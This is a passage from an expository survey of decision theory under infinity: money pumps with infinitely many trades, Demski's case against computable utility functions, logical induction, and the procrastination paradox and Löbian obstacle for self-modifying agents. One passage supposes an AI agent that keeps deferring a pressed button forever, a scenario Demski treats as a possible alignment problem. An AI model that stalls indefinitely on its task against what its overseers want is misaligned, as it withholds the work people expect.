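They also argue that such results have less to do with one agent's unlimited utility than with an unlimited supply of money. With infinitely many friends in a line, numbered from 0, friend 1 can hand $1 to friend 0, friend 2 can hand $2 to friend 1, and so on. Everyone ends up a dollar richer, though nobody outside the line has put any money in.

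### A loop that closes only at infinity

In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) identify a structure that these puzzles share and call it *discontinuity at infinity*. Choices that each seem reasonable lead towards a limiting choice that is much worse than their values would suggest. Eve's utility approaches 1 as she takes more pieces, but it is −9 if she takes them all.

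They sometimes use a simpler version in which Eve loses Eden only if she takes every piece, and cannot take any more once she has refused one. Let A be taking every piece and Aₙ be taking exactly the first n. Eve's preferences are then

A ≺ A₁ ≺ A₂ ≺ A₃ ≺ … → A,

where the arrow means that the options converge to A, because Aₙ agrees with A about the first n pieces. Each step is an improvement, and yet the steps lead back to the worst option on the list. Bartha and colleagues call this *transfinite intransitivity*. It resembles the academic's circular preferences among three contracts, but no finite number of steps completes the circle, and Eve's preferences satisfy the ordinary transitivity axiom.

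Such a loop is impossible if utility is continuous, meaning that options close to one another always have similar utilities. Bartha and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Suppose that the utilities of options near A approach a definite limit. Then a loop closes at A exactly when two conditions hold:

- A's own utility is below that limit.
- However close to A we look, some other option also has a utility below the limit.

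The second condition allows the options to keep improving. The button that gives one unit on whatever day the agent presses it meets only the first condition, because pressing later is never better. Eve's case meets both conditions.

The loop makes Eve vulnerable to a kind of money pump. Suppose she is due to take every piece. She would pay to exchange this for taking only the first piece. She would then accept a free exchange for the first two, then the first three, and so on. If someone makes infinitely many such offers, faster and faster, and the result is the limit of the exchanges, she ends up due to take every piece again, having paid and gained nothing. Yet it seems reasonable for her to want to stay in Eden and, if she can, to eat more apple.

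### Can Eve predict her way out?

In the simpler version, a refusal ends the offers, so Eve has reason to consider what she will do later, and her choices so far might help her predict it. Suppose she starts with a one-in-a-million credence that she will take every piece, and otherwise expects an even chance of stopping at each one. As she keeps taking pieces, she becomes more confident that she will never stop. Bartha and colleagues show that this confidence approaches certainty if it starts above zero.

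Taking the ninth piece would raise her credence that she will take them all to about 1 in 2,000. The risk of losing ten units would lower her expected utility by about 0.005, while the ninth piece and any that follow would add only about 0.003 on average. She therefore refuses the ninth piece and keeps 255/256 of the apple.

But this works only if Eve doesn't foresee her refusal. If she can work out in advance that she will refuse the ninth piece, her credence that she will take every piece should be zero. Ordinary updating can't raise a credence of zero, however many pieces she takes, so the danger seems to vanish and she has no reason to refuse the ninth piece.

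Bartha and colleagues therefore also consider Eve's credences about what she would do at each piece if she got that far, even when she is certain that she won't. As she deliberates, whenever taking a piece looks better than refusing it, she becomes more confident that she would take it, and whenever refusing looks better, less confident. They prove that this process can settle only when each of these credences is 0 or 1.

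If her chances of refusing later pieces add up to infinity, she is certain to stop eventually. Taking the next piece then looks safe, so any credence between 0 and 1 that she will take it rises. If those chances have a finite sum, then far enough along the series she is almost certain to take all the remaining pieces. Refusing the next piece then looks better, so any credence between 0 and 1 that she will take it falls.

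This doesn't settle what Eve should do, because under the revision rule a credence of 0 or 1 never changes, even if it is unreasonable. No complete policy is rational at every piece. Taking a piece is better than refusing it exactly when she would refuse some later piece. So a policy of taking every piece from some point on is wrong at that point. Under any other policy, she would refuse infinitely many pieces if she reached them. Each of those refusals is also wrong, because she would refuse a later piece and so could safely have taken that one.

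The man in Purgatory faces the same problem if refusing a deal ends the offers. *A paradox for supertask decision makers* (Bacon, 2011) describes other infinite series of choices in which an agent can choose rationally at any one point but not at every point.

### What happens to money-pump arguments

Bartha and colleagues conclude that money-pump arguments are invalid if neither binding nor deliberation solves Eve's problem. If Eve's preferences are rational and still lead to a predictable loss, such a loss doesn't prove irrationality, and we can no longer use it to defend the axioms of expected utility theory.

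Showing that Eve could avoid disaster by planning doesn't obviously save the arguments either. If a rational agent would commit itself to a plan or stick to one, the academic with circular preferences could do so too, and keep the original contract without paying the dean. To use the arguments, we would have to explain why planning protects Eve but not the academic.

The natural reply is to limit money-pump arguments to finite series of trades. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that arguments from sure losses have "no force in infinite cases", and their reasoning supports this limit. Such arguments assume that a package of bets is favourable if each bet in it is favourable whatever other bets the agent accepts. We can prove this for a finite package by adding the bets one at a time. Each addition is an improvement, so the complete package is better than nothing. This proof fails for an infinite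 package because there is no last addition, and Eve's apple shows that the whole package can then be terrible.

This limit still allows the pumps that matter most to expected utility theory. The dean makes the academic three offers, Kay receives at most four, and the pumps against Allais preferences involve only a few choices, so Eve's case does not refute any of them.

But requiring a finite number of trades doesn't exclude every doubtful case. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, describes a pump with only two moves. An agent first chooses any finite number of days in Paradise, and can then buy one more day for a small fee. If each extra day is worth more than the fee, the agent pays, whatever number it chose, although it could have chosen the longer stay for free. The same pump works against Eve. She first chooses A or one of the options A₁, A₂ and so on, and can then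 pay a fee to move to the next on the list. The fees shrink as the pieces do.

Kowalczyk thinks these cases have different explanations. In Paradise, the set of options is not compact, because the ever-longer stays do not converge to any available option. No first choice is permissible, so we cannot say that the agent's preferences permit choices that lead to a loss. If eternity in Paradise were also available, the agent would choose that and lose nothing.

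Kowalczyk's answer for Eve depends on how she loses Eden. If she suddenly vanishes from the Garden after accepting every offer, the outcomes in which she stays do not converge to the one in which she leaves, and the explanation is the same as for Paradise. Suppose instead that each piece brings her departure closer, so that she must leave by half past one if she takes one piece, by a quarter past if she takes two, and so on towards one o'clock. The outcomes then do converge, and Kowalczyk blames Eve's preferences. Eve would give up almost all her remaining time in Eden for a sliver of apple, but would also give up almost the whole apple for a moment longer in Eden. On this account, it is an overreaction to conclude that money-pump arguments are invalid.

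That is a fair criticism of this greedy Eve, but it is harder to accept as a general rule. The immortal with the EverBetter Wine prefers each later drinking date to the one before. If we treat histories as close when they agree for a long time, the histories in which she drinks later and later converge to the one in which she never drinks. Her preferences therefore also contain a loop, although she only wants a better glass of wine and does not mind waiting.

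Infinitely many possible prizes can cause trouble even when the agent chooses between only two options at a time. Arntzenius and colleagues describe two lottery tickets, A and B, whose values are always powers of two. If either ticket is worth $1, the other is worth $2. Otherwise, given the value of either ticket, the other has a 3/7 chance of being worth twice as much and a 4/7 chance of being worth half as much. If either ticket is worth $4, for example, the other is worth about $4.57 on average.

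In their game, you learn A's value and may pay a cent for an exchange in which you receive the difference if B is worth more and owe it if B is worth less. You then forget A's value, learn B's, and may pay another cent for the reverse exchange. Both exchanges look favourable, but they cancel out and cost you two cents. Two friends who share their winnings lose two cents in the same way without forgetting anything, if each learns the value of a different ticket and they cannot bind themselves to an agreement. Lin also forgot nothing, and she wasted her $50 after only a couple of decisions.

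So the arguments must be limited further, to cases with finitely many trades, options and possible outcomes. In these cases, an expected utility maximiser whose utilities stay fixed, and which remembers what it learns and uses backward induction, never suffers a sure loss that it could have avoided. Such a loss therefore does distinguish agents that violate the axioms from those that satisfy them.

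The limit is easiest to justify in the Paradise case, where anyone who values each extra day at more than the fee will lose, so the loss can't reveal a special defect. It is harder to justify for Lin, because an agent with limited utility would have avoided her loss. To excuse Lin and still condemn the academic, we must already think it more reasonable to value every dollar equally than to have circular preferences. The money pump can't support that judgement, because both lose money.

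## Must an agent be able to compute its utility function?

Eve's preferences form a loop because her utility drops suddenly at infinity. No computer program can calculate a utility function with a drop like this. If a rational agent had to be able to compute its own utility function, Eve's preferences would be irrational, and many procrastination problems could not arise. Abram Demski argues against this requirement in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). On Demski's view, an agent needs only coherent estimates of how good various events would be, which it can have without a computable utility function.

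### Reductive utility

Demski's target is a view that the post calls *reductive utility*. It has three tenets:

1. A rational agent's beliefs are about which possible world is the actual one, where a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
2. A utility function that assigns a real number to each world represents the agent's preferences.
3. A program can compute this function.

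Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not support the claim that an agent must be able to compute its utility function. Demski had heard people defend this view in conversation but could not recall seeing it in print, and admits that it may be a straw man. The usual reason for the claim is that an agent has to use its utility function to make decisions, so something in its brain or code must be able to evaluate the function. It is also hard to see what it would mean for an agent that is itself a computation to have uncomputable preferences.

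The second tenet is demanding too. If worlds are arrangements of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function must be able to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. The tenet also rules out uncertainty about what is valuable once all the physical facts are known.

Demski rejects this reading of expected utility theory but keeps the theory. The agent still has probabilities and numbers that measure how much it wants things, and it still averages those numbers, weighted by the probabilities. That is why the title calls the case "orthodox".

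### A button whose value no program can compute

An agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write each world as an infinite string of digits, with a 1 for each day the agent presses the button and a 0 for each day it doesn't.

A program computes a utility function if, given any world and any margin of error ε above zero, it prints a number within ε of that world's utility and then stops. It can read only finitely many digits before it stops. The obvious program for this button looks for a 1 and prints 10 when it finds one, but in the world 000… it searches forever. Every other program fails as well:

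1. Suppose a program computes the utility. Give it the world 000… and a margin of error of 1.
2. It must print a number between −11 and −9 and stop, after reading no further than some digit N.
3. Now give it a world in which the agent first presses the button on day N + 1. The first N digits are the same as before, so the program prints the same number.
4. This world has a utility of 10, so the program is wrong by at least 19.

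A faster computer would not help, because no finite part of the string contains the answer.

The same reasoning shows that every computable utility function is continuous, if we count two worlds as close when they agree for a long time from the start. If a program computes a world's utility to within ε and stops after reading N digits, it prints the same number for every world that begins with those digits. The utilities of these worlds are all within ε of that number, so they differ by at most 2ε. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) relies on the more general fact that a function is continuous wherever it is computable.

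A continuous utility function need not be computable. Suppose that pressing on day t adds (1/2)ᵗ units if the t-th program in a fixed list of all programs eventually halts, and adds nothing otherwise. This function is continuous because all the days after day n can together add at most (1/2)ⁿ units. But a program that computed it could also determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that in general.

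Requiring a computable utility function would exclude the button worth 1 − (1/2)ᵗ, which has a similar drop. It would also exclude the St. Petersburg game, as Demski points out. If the coin keeps landing heads, a program has to stop reading flips at some point and print a number, even though the first tails may still come later and bring an enormous prize. The requirement would not help an agent that can name any number and receive that much utility, because this utility is easy to compute but there is still no largest number to name.

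Demski's own button has many best policies. Pressing it on day 1 or on day 1,000 is worth 10, and no policy is worth more. The numbered argument against expected utility theory therefore doesn't apply, because it requires every option to be worse than some other option. Casper credited Demski with the claim that procrastination problems count against utility functions in general, but this example shows only that an agent can have a clear preference, with an obvious best choice, that no computable utility function represents.

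Someone who accepts reductive utility can welcome this result because it rules out a troublesome kind of preference. But some ordinary wishes have the same form. For example, a person may want life never to die out, and no finite stretch of history can confirm that it never will.

We could also require only that a program's guess eventually be right. A program could start with the guess −10 and change it to 10 if it ever finds a 1. Its guess is eventually right in every world and changes at most once, but in the world 000… the program can never confirm that its guess is final.

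### Valuing events instead of worlds

Demski's first alternative is the theory that Jeffrey and Bolker developed in the 1960s. It gives probabilities and utilities to propositions, such as "I go for a swim", and does not define the utility of a proposition from the utilities of complete worlds. If A and B are incompatible, meaning that they cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

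*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) uses the example of a swim during which the swimmer may get cramp. Suppose the probability of swimming without cramp is 0.45 and its utility is 10, while the probability of swimming with cramp is 0.05 and its utility is −20. The utility of swimming is the probability-weighted average, (4.5 − 1)/0.5 = 7. The utility of swimming with cramp is also an average, because the swimmer may or may not drown, and we can divide those cases further. In Bolker's version of the theory, every proposition divides in this way, so no proposition describes a single complete world.

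The theory has its own representation theorem. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy two further axioms:

- **Averaging:** if the agent prefers A to B and they are incompatible, then "A or B" ranks between them. If it is indifferent between A and B, it is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
- **Impartiality:** suppose the agent is indifferent between two incompatible propositions, A and B. To test whether it considers them equally likely, we can join each to a third proposition C that it values differently, and see whether "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C". The answer must be the same for every such C.

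Broome concedes that impartiality is hard to justify without assuming expected utility theory, but says the same of a corresponding axiom of Savage's. The theory does not need the independence axiom, because it does not require the agent to rank gambles with artificial probabilities. It does need completeness, so it excludes agents like Kay, who cannot compare some of their options.

Preferences determine less about an agent's probabilities and utilities in this theory. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it rains. Its preferences fit a probability of 1/2 for rain, with utilities of 1 for rain and −1 for no rain. They fit a probability of 3/4 with utilities of 2/3 and −2 equally well, and the average utility is 0 in both cases. Preferences determine the probabilities only if utility has no upper or lower limit. The theory allows such utilities because it has no artificial probabilities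 from which to construct a St. Petersburg game.

An agent in this theory can also have probabilities for its own actions. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025), a later post that defends the theory against Savage's, stresses this advantage. Savage keeps acts separate from the states of the world, so his agent has no probability for "I will press the button tomorrow". Jeffrey's agent can have this probability, which it needs in the button problem.

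Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to never pressing the button. It spreads the other 0.9 over the coming days by halves, so the probability of pressing on day 1 is 0.45, on day 2 it is 0.225, and so on. Its estimate at the start is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After n days without a press, 0.9/2ⁿ remains for pressing later, and the averaging formula gives

10 × (0.9/2ⁿ − 0.1) / (0.9/2ⁿ + 0.1) = 10 × (9 − 2ⁿ) / (9 + 2ⁿ).

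| Days without a press | Probability of never pressing | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 1 | about 0.18 | about 6.4 |
| 2 | about 0.31 | about 3.8 |
| 3 | about 0.47 | about 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.64 | −2.8 |
| 10 | about 0.99 | about −9.8 |

A short program can compute every number in the table, although no program can compute the utility function. On day 1, pressing is worth 10 and waiting is worth about 6.4, so the agent should press at once. It should press at once whenever it thinks there is any chance that it will never press if it waits.

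Demski's own example gives never pressing the button a probability of 1/2. Demski acknowledges that an agent with an ordinary utility function over worlds could make the same estimates. The example therefore supports the claim that an agent needs to be able to compute its estimates but not the utility function they average, and this claim does not depend on Jeffrey and Bolker's theory.

The estimate falls partly because each day of waiting is evidence that the agent is the kind that never presses. Broome thinks that treating choices as evidence makes the theory doubtful as a guide to decisions. In a prisoner's dilemma with a twin who thinks alike, for example, the theory favours cooperating merely because cooperation indicates that the twin will cooperate too. He recommends it as a theory of how good an event would be. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* replies that the framework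 does not dictate a rule for choosing, and that causal decision theorists can use it too. Causal and evidential theorists agree about Demski's button, since pressing it guarantees the best result.

### Estimates that are hard to exploit

The example does not explain where the agent's probabilities come from. An agent that knows its own program could in principle deduce some of what it will do. Standard probability theory assumes that it has already done so, because the theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, however long the proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, but a reasoner that has not done the calculation should give it a probability of about 10 per cent.

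Their solution treats probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.1 means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 10 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction keeps producing theorems. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices. A strategy is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some power of the number of days, though *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this choice is not crucial.

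Many good properties follow from this condition. Suppose a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, and its profit would grow without limit. The condition rules this out, so a logical inductor's prices must settle down. Similar arguments show that the prices satisfy the laws of probability in the limit, and that the reasoner learns to trust easily recognised patterns of theorems long before it can prove them.

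The condition is a weaker form of the ban on sure losses that supports ordinary probability theory, because it counts only losses that a trader could find with a reasonable amount of computing. Demski proposes the same standard for desires. The agent treats utility as one more uncertain quantity and updates its estimate however it likes, as long as nobody can easily exploit the result. It uses no function from worlds to numbers. This is a sketch, not a finished theory of choice. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not make decisions, uses resources inefficiently and guarantees good results only in the long run.

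Demski also admits that when delay is beneficial, such an agent "could totally procrastinate forever". Suppose the agent falsely believes that it will eventually press the button. No finite period of waiting can prove this belief false, although pressing the button would prove it true. A trader who bets against the belief therefore never collects, so nobody can make a sure profit from the mistake.

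To see how the agent could wait forever, suppose pressing on day t is worth 100 × 1.2ᵗ and never pressing is worth −10. If the agent always gives a probability of 0.9 to pressing eventually, then waiting on day t is worth at least

0.9 × 100 × 1.2ᵗ⁺¹ − 0.1 × 10 = 108 × 1.2ᵗ − 1,

which is always more than 100 × 1.2ᵗ. The agent waits every day and never presses.

An agent with the probabilities in the table would wait on the first two days and press on the third, when pressing is worth about 173 and waiting about 133. It has divided its 0.9 among particular days, so each day that passes lowers its confidence. A logical inductor need not lose confidence like this. Garrabrant and colleagues show that when programs of an easily recognised kind never halt, a logical inductor learns to expect them to run for a very long time, but it may still expect them to halt eventually. Demski compares this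 to believing in nonstandard numbers. A consistent theory can include the statement that some number has a property, along with statements that 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number lack it.

On this approach, waiting forever can be coherent, and Demski accepts that an agent can make mistakes when it examines its own future choices. People might object strongly if a system they built behaved this way, so Demski counts the behaviour as a possible alignment problem and leaves open how to correct it.

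### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the theory of agents, called utility functions with sudden drops "strange and poorly motivated" and commented that they may leave an agent with no optimal policy. That objection applies to buttons whose reward keeps rising, but not to the +10/−10 button, which has optimal policies.

Demski replied that an agent could aim for bounded loss, meaning that it is never perfect but the loss from its mistakes is limited. Whenever the supremum is finite, near-optimal policies can keep the loss small, but logical induction does not ensure that the agent follows one. Demski conceded that limiting losses is harder for utility than for beliefs. Since there is no foolproof way to tell whether an agent will procrastinate forever, Demski would measure the loss by human judgement. The system is making a mistake if a person watching it would tell it to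 press the button now.

Demski allows sudden drops mainly because a theory of rational preference should include every preference that others cannot exploit. A narrower theory may exclude some preferences that people actually have. For example, someone might value beautiful things whether or not anyone ever sees them, and it is unclear what kind of object this value attaches to. People also combine outlooks that use different concepts, such as classical economics and a hippie's talk of good energy, and they may never finish working out how to do so. Demski admitted to having done nothing yet to test the hunch that a broader theory would help.

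Kosoy found the example of unobserved beauty ill-defined. Kosoy sees people as only partly coherent, so we should model their preferences as changing over time and not expect principles of rationality to reconcile their outlooks. Kosoy also proposed defining utility directly on the things an agent cares about, such as people, and letting the agent learn the underlying physics later. The agent would then keep its utility function without needing to detect beauty among quarks.

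In a later review of the post, Kosoy agreed that the choice of concepts is a real problem but thought that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify a language for the propositions and explain how observations change their values. Kosoy also doubted that we need uncomputable utility functions, since researchers do not yet thoroughly understand agents with computable ones. That is a reasonable argument for studying computable utility functions first, but it does not show that an uncomputable preference is irrational.

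Kosoy's most serious objection is that an agent may be unable to compute its estimates either. Suppose someone writes a random program by tossing a fair coin for each digit, and the agent presses the button on day n exactly if the program halts after n steps. We can compute the probability of a press on any given day, because a program can read only finitely many digits in n steps. But the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. This number, Chaitin's constant Ω, is uncomputable. The expected utility is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too.

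Ω is uncomputable because anyone who knew it accurately enough could tell which programs halt. Suppose we know that Ω is at least q and less than q + (1/2)ⁿ. We run all programs side by side until the total probability of those that have halted is at least q. A program of n digits or fewer has a probability of at least (1/2)ⁿ, so if another one halted later, the total would exceed Ω. Any program of that length that is still running will therefore never halt. We would then have solved the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve.

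Ackerman and colleagues construct two quantities whose joint probabilities are computable, although the probabilities of one given the other are not. This result strengthens the objection less than it seems to, because it applies when the agent learns the exact value of a continuous quantity. If the agent learns one of a discrete set of facts, such as that ten days have passed without a press, it can compute the new probabilities by division. Kosoy's example is instead uncomputable because the event "the agent ever presses" depends on infinitely many days.

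Reductive utility has an advantage here. If one program can compute the utility of every endless string of digits, and another can compute the probability of every finite beginning, then the expected utility is computable too. For any margin of error, the first N digits determine the utility closely enough for some N, and we can average over the finitely many possibilities. Without a computable utility function, expected utilities may be computable, as in the table, or uncomputable, as in Kosoy's example. A logical inductor would still produce an estimate every day in Kosoy's case, but the estimates would not be guaranteed to approach 20Ω − 10. Kosoy remained unconvinced that logical induction solves the problem.

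### Two worlds or infinitely many

A commenter called zulupineapple later objected that Demski had made the button example's utility function uncomputable by describing the world badly. If all that matters is whether the agent ever presses the button, two possible worlds are enough, one with a utility of 10 and the other with −10, and a simple program can compute that function.

Demski answered that the agent cannot observe which of the two worlds it is in. It sees only whether it has pressed the button on a particular day, so its model of the world should represent each day separately. Demski also added a daily reward to the example, so that two worlds would no longer be enough to describe it. These rewards are discounted so heavily that all of them together matter less than whether the agent presses the button.

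As zulupineapple acknowledged, the simpler description moves the difficulty from the utility function to the probabilities. The agent must still work out the probability that it is in the world where it presses, and Kosoy's example makes that probability uncomputable. The simpler description therefore saves the third tenet but doesn't make the agent's decision easier.

In reply, Demski said that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory does not require probabilities to add up correctly over infinitely many days, a rule that no agent could check by examining a finite number of its beliefs. This is true of the averaging formula but less clearly true of Bolker's theorem. As Broome presents it, the theorem assumes that infinite combinations such as "I press on day 1, or day 2, or day 3, and so on" are propositions that the agent can rank. Giving up the rule also has a drawback, because the rule makes the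 agent in the table lose confidence as it waits.

Demski conceded that the post makes a weak case against utility functions as such, and that it shows only that one view of them has an alternative that may be more useful. Any ordinary combination of probabilities and utilities fits Jeffrey and Bolker's theory. Demski had heard that a conversion in the other direction exists but had not found it. Demski also suspected, without a detailed proof, that the theory covers more computable agents. In another comment, Demski called the contrast with reductive utility a false dichotomy set up for illustration. An agent could define its beliefs on events, define its utilities on events, or do without a computable utility function, and none of these choices requires all the others.

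According to zulupineapple, an agent that had to remember the whole history of the world would run out of storage long before computability mattered. Demski agreed that realistic limits make both theories implausible to the extent that they need infinitely large representations, but thought that short propositions suit a limited agent better than complete worlds.

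## Agents that rely on their future selves

Demski's agent can go on believing that it will press the button one day, because no finite wait proves the belief false. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky showed that even an agent that acts only on mathematical proofs can wait forever, and called the puzzle the procrastination paradox. In *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, lists Yudkowsky's note among the results of a workshop it held that December.

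The paradox uses a button like the earlier one, which is worth one unit whenever the agent presses it. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), if the agent waits, the same program faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or have found an argument that a later successor will, so waiting does no harm. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

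### An agent that acts on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares make this precise with an agent that has a default action and a *suggester*, a clever program that the agent does not fully trust. The suggester may propose a different action, with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise it takes the default.

The proof must use a fixed theory T, a set of axioms with the usual rules of logic. A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction and *sound* if everything it proves is true. If T is sound, the agent does at least as well as its default, no matter how bad the suggester is.

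For the button, the default is to press it, which is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's choice at the next step is worth. To justify waiting, the suggester has to prove that this is at least 1, and it can do so if the agent trusts its successor's proofs. If □φ means "the successor's theory proves φ", the trust assumption is that, for every statement φ,

T proves: □φ → φ.

The suggester can then prove that waiting is safe:

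1. At the next step, the successor will either press the button or wait.
2. If it presses, waiting now is worth 1.
3. If it waits, it has checked a proof that waiting at that step is worth at least 1.
4. By the trust assumption, whatever the successor has proved is true, so waiting now is worth at least 1 in this case too.
5. Waiting now is therefore at least as good as pressing.

Step 4 uses the trust assumption. Every successor finds the same proof, so no agent ever presses the button. Waiting is therefore worth 0, and the statement they have all proved is false.

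The mistake is consistent with the definition of the value of waiting. If all the successors wait, the definition requires only that waiting be worth the same today as tomorrow. A value of 1 on every day meets this requirement, and so does the correct value of 0. The Bellman equation for the button with rising rewards had false solutions for the same reason.

### Why the agent cannot have this trust

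The agent and its successor use the same theory, so the trust assumption requires T to prove that its own proofs are reliable. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if a program can list its axioms and it is strong enough for basic arithmetic. When φ is "0 = 1", the trust assumption requires T to prove that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since T also proves that 0 is not 1, it can prove that it does not prove 0 = 1, and therefore that it is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, T is then inconsistent.

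Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 is more general. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. We can derive this from Gödel's theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Add the axiom "φ is false" to T, and call the new theory T*.
2. T* proves that T does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T creates no contradiction. So T* proves that T* is consistent.
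4. By Gödel's theorem, T* is inconsistent. Adding "φ is false" to T therefore does lead to a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

So if an agent adopts the modest-sounding principle "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" for a doubtful φ, it can use the principle itself to prove φ. An agent that adopts it for every φ can prove anything, including, in Fallenstein and Soares's example, that its successor's default is the worst of all possible policies.

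The difficulty remains when agents have limited computing power. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. The difficulty also arises when agents are not described as theorem provers. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent once the agents can reason about themselves. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

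According to *Self-referential theories* (2020), an idealised machine that knows only truths cannot know both that it is truthful and exactly what its code is. However, Timothy Carlson proved that it can know that it is truthful and has some code, without knowing which code. The agent with the button needs to know both the exact code and that the machine running it is truthful, because its argument relies on its successor's code as well as its successor's reliability.

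### The opposite failure

We could drop the trust assumption and let the agent use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent then cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button by default. But it also cannot approve harmless changes to itself.

Suppose the agent considers replacing only its suggester with a faster one. The new agent will take either its default action or an action that it has proved to be at least as good. People who believe that ZFC is sound can conclude that the change is safe. The agent would have to reach this conclusion in ZFC, but it needs the trust assumption to get from "the new agent has proved that this action is good" to "this action is good". Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. "Tiling" refers to agents that approve the construction of very similar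 agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why delegation is harder than approving a single action. An agent that delegates to a second agent must accept in advance every judgement the second agent might make, rather than just one. One solution is to forbid the second agent to act and use it only to look for proofs. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean making parts of its code off limits.

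Another precaution would be to accept only strict improvements. The argument for waiting would then fail, because a successor that presses the button gains no more than the agent would gain by pressing it now. But the agent would also have to reject any change that is only as good as leaving things alone. Requiring strict improvement also causes a problem for Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it proves that this is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory could prove anything, so if the machine carried on, it might by luck approve the best possible policy. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

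*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) takes a more practical approach, in which a small independent checker examines a proof for each change a system tries to make to itself. In the main example, a programming language can change its own rules, but only in ways that don't change the results of existing programs. The checker accepts a rule under which "2 3 4", previously meaningless, gives the product 24, and rejects one that would double every number. The system can even change the checker if another checker one level up approves. This works without general trust because each proof concerns a specific change. Amin lists as an open question the theory of what happens when such reasoning repeats from level to level.

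### Series of theories

Löb's theorem applies when the agent and its successor use the same theory, so a natural remedy is to give the successor a different one. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the trust assumption for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. These theories are consistent under a standard assumption about very large infinite sets.

This approach gets the button pressed. An agent that has reached T₀ and will keep using it cannot justify waiting, so it presses. The agent before it, using T₁, can prove that waiting is safe, and so can the earlier ones. If the first agent uses T₇, the agents wait seven times and press the button at the eighth step. The delay doesn't matter to them because they don't care when the button is pressed. But the agent can approve only seven rewrites in this way before it meets the Löbian obstacle again.

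Herreshoff found an endless series of consistent theories in which each proves that everything the next one proves is true. With these theories, an agent could approve successors forever. However, the theories are unsound, as the procrastination paradox shows. If each successive agent uses the next theory in the series, each can prove that a later agent will press the button. None of them presses it, so every theory has proved something false. The paradox also proves that no endless series with this much trust is sound if a program can list it.

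Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives a sound series by asking for less. Each theory Tₙ consists of the standard axioms of arithmetic, known as Peano arithmetic, and one more axiom:

if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, a mechanical check confirms for any particular n that n encodes no such proof, so each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. To show that the theories are consistent, Fallenstein first supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. There is then a smallest number N that encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so the extra axiom of T_N has no effect, and T_N is just Peano arithmetic. The theory before it adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the one before that adds the axiom that this larger theory is consistent, and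 so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove that all of these theories are consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.

Suppose that T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction, and would thereby prove that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. Each theory proves that the next is consistent and could also verify any contradiction in it, so the later theories are consistent too. All the extra axioms are therefore true, so the theories are sound.

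An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust any Π₁ statement that the theory proves. A Π₁ statement is a statement that every number passes a certain test, where a program can carry out the test on any given number. If the statement is false, some number fails the test, and the successor's theory can prove this by computing the test's result for that number. If the theory also proved the statement, it would be inconsistent.

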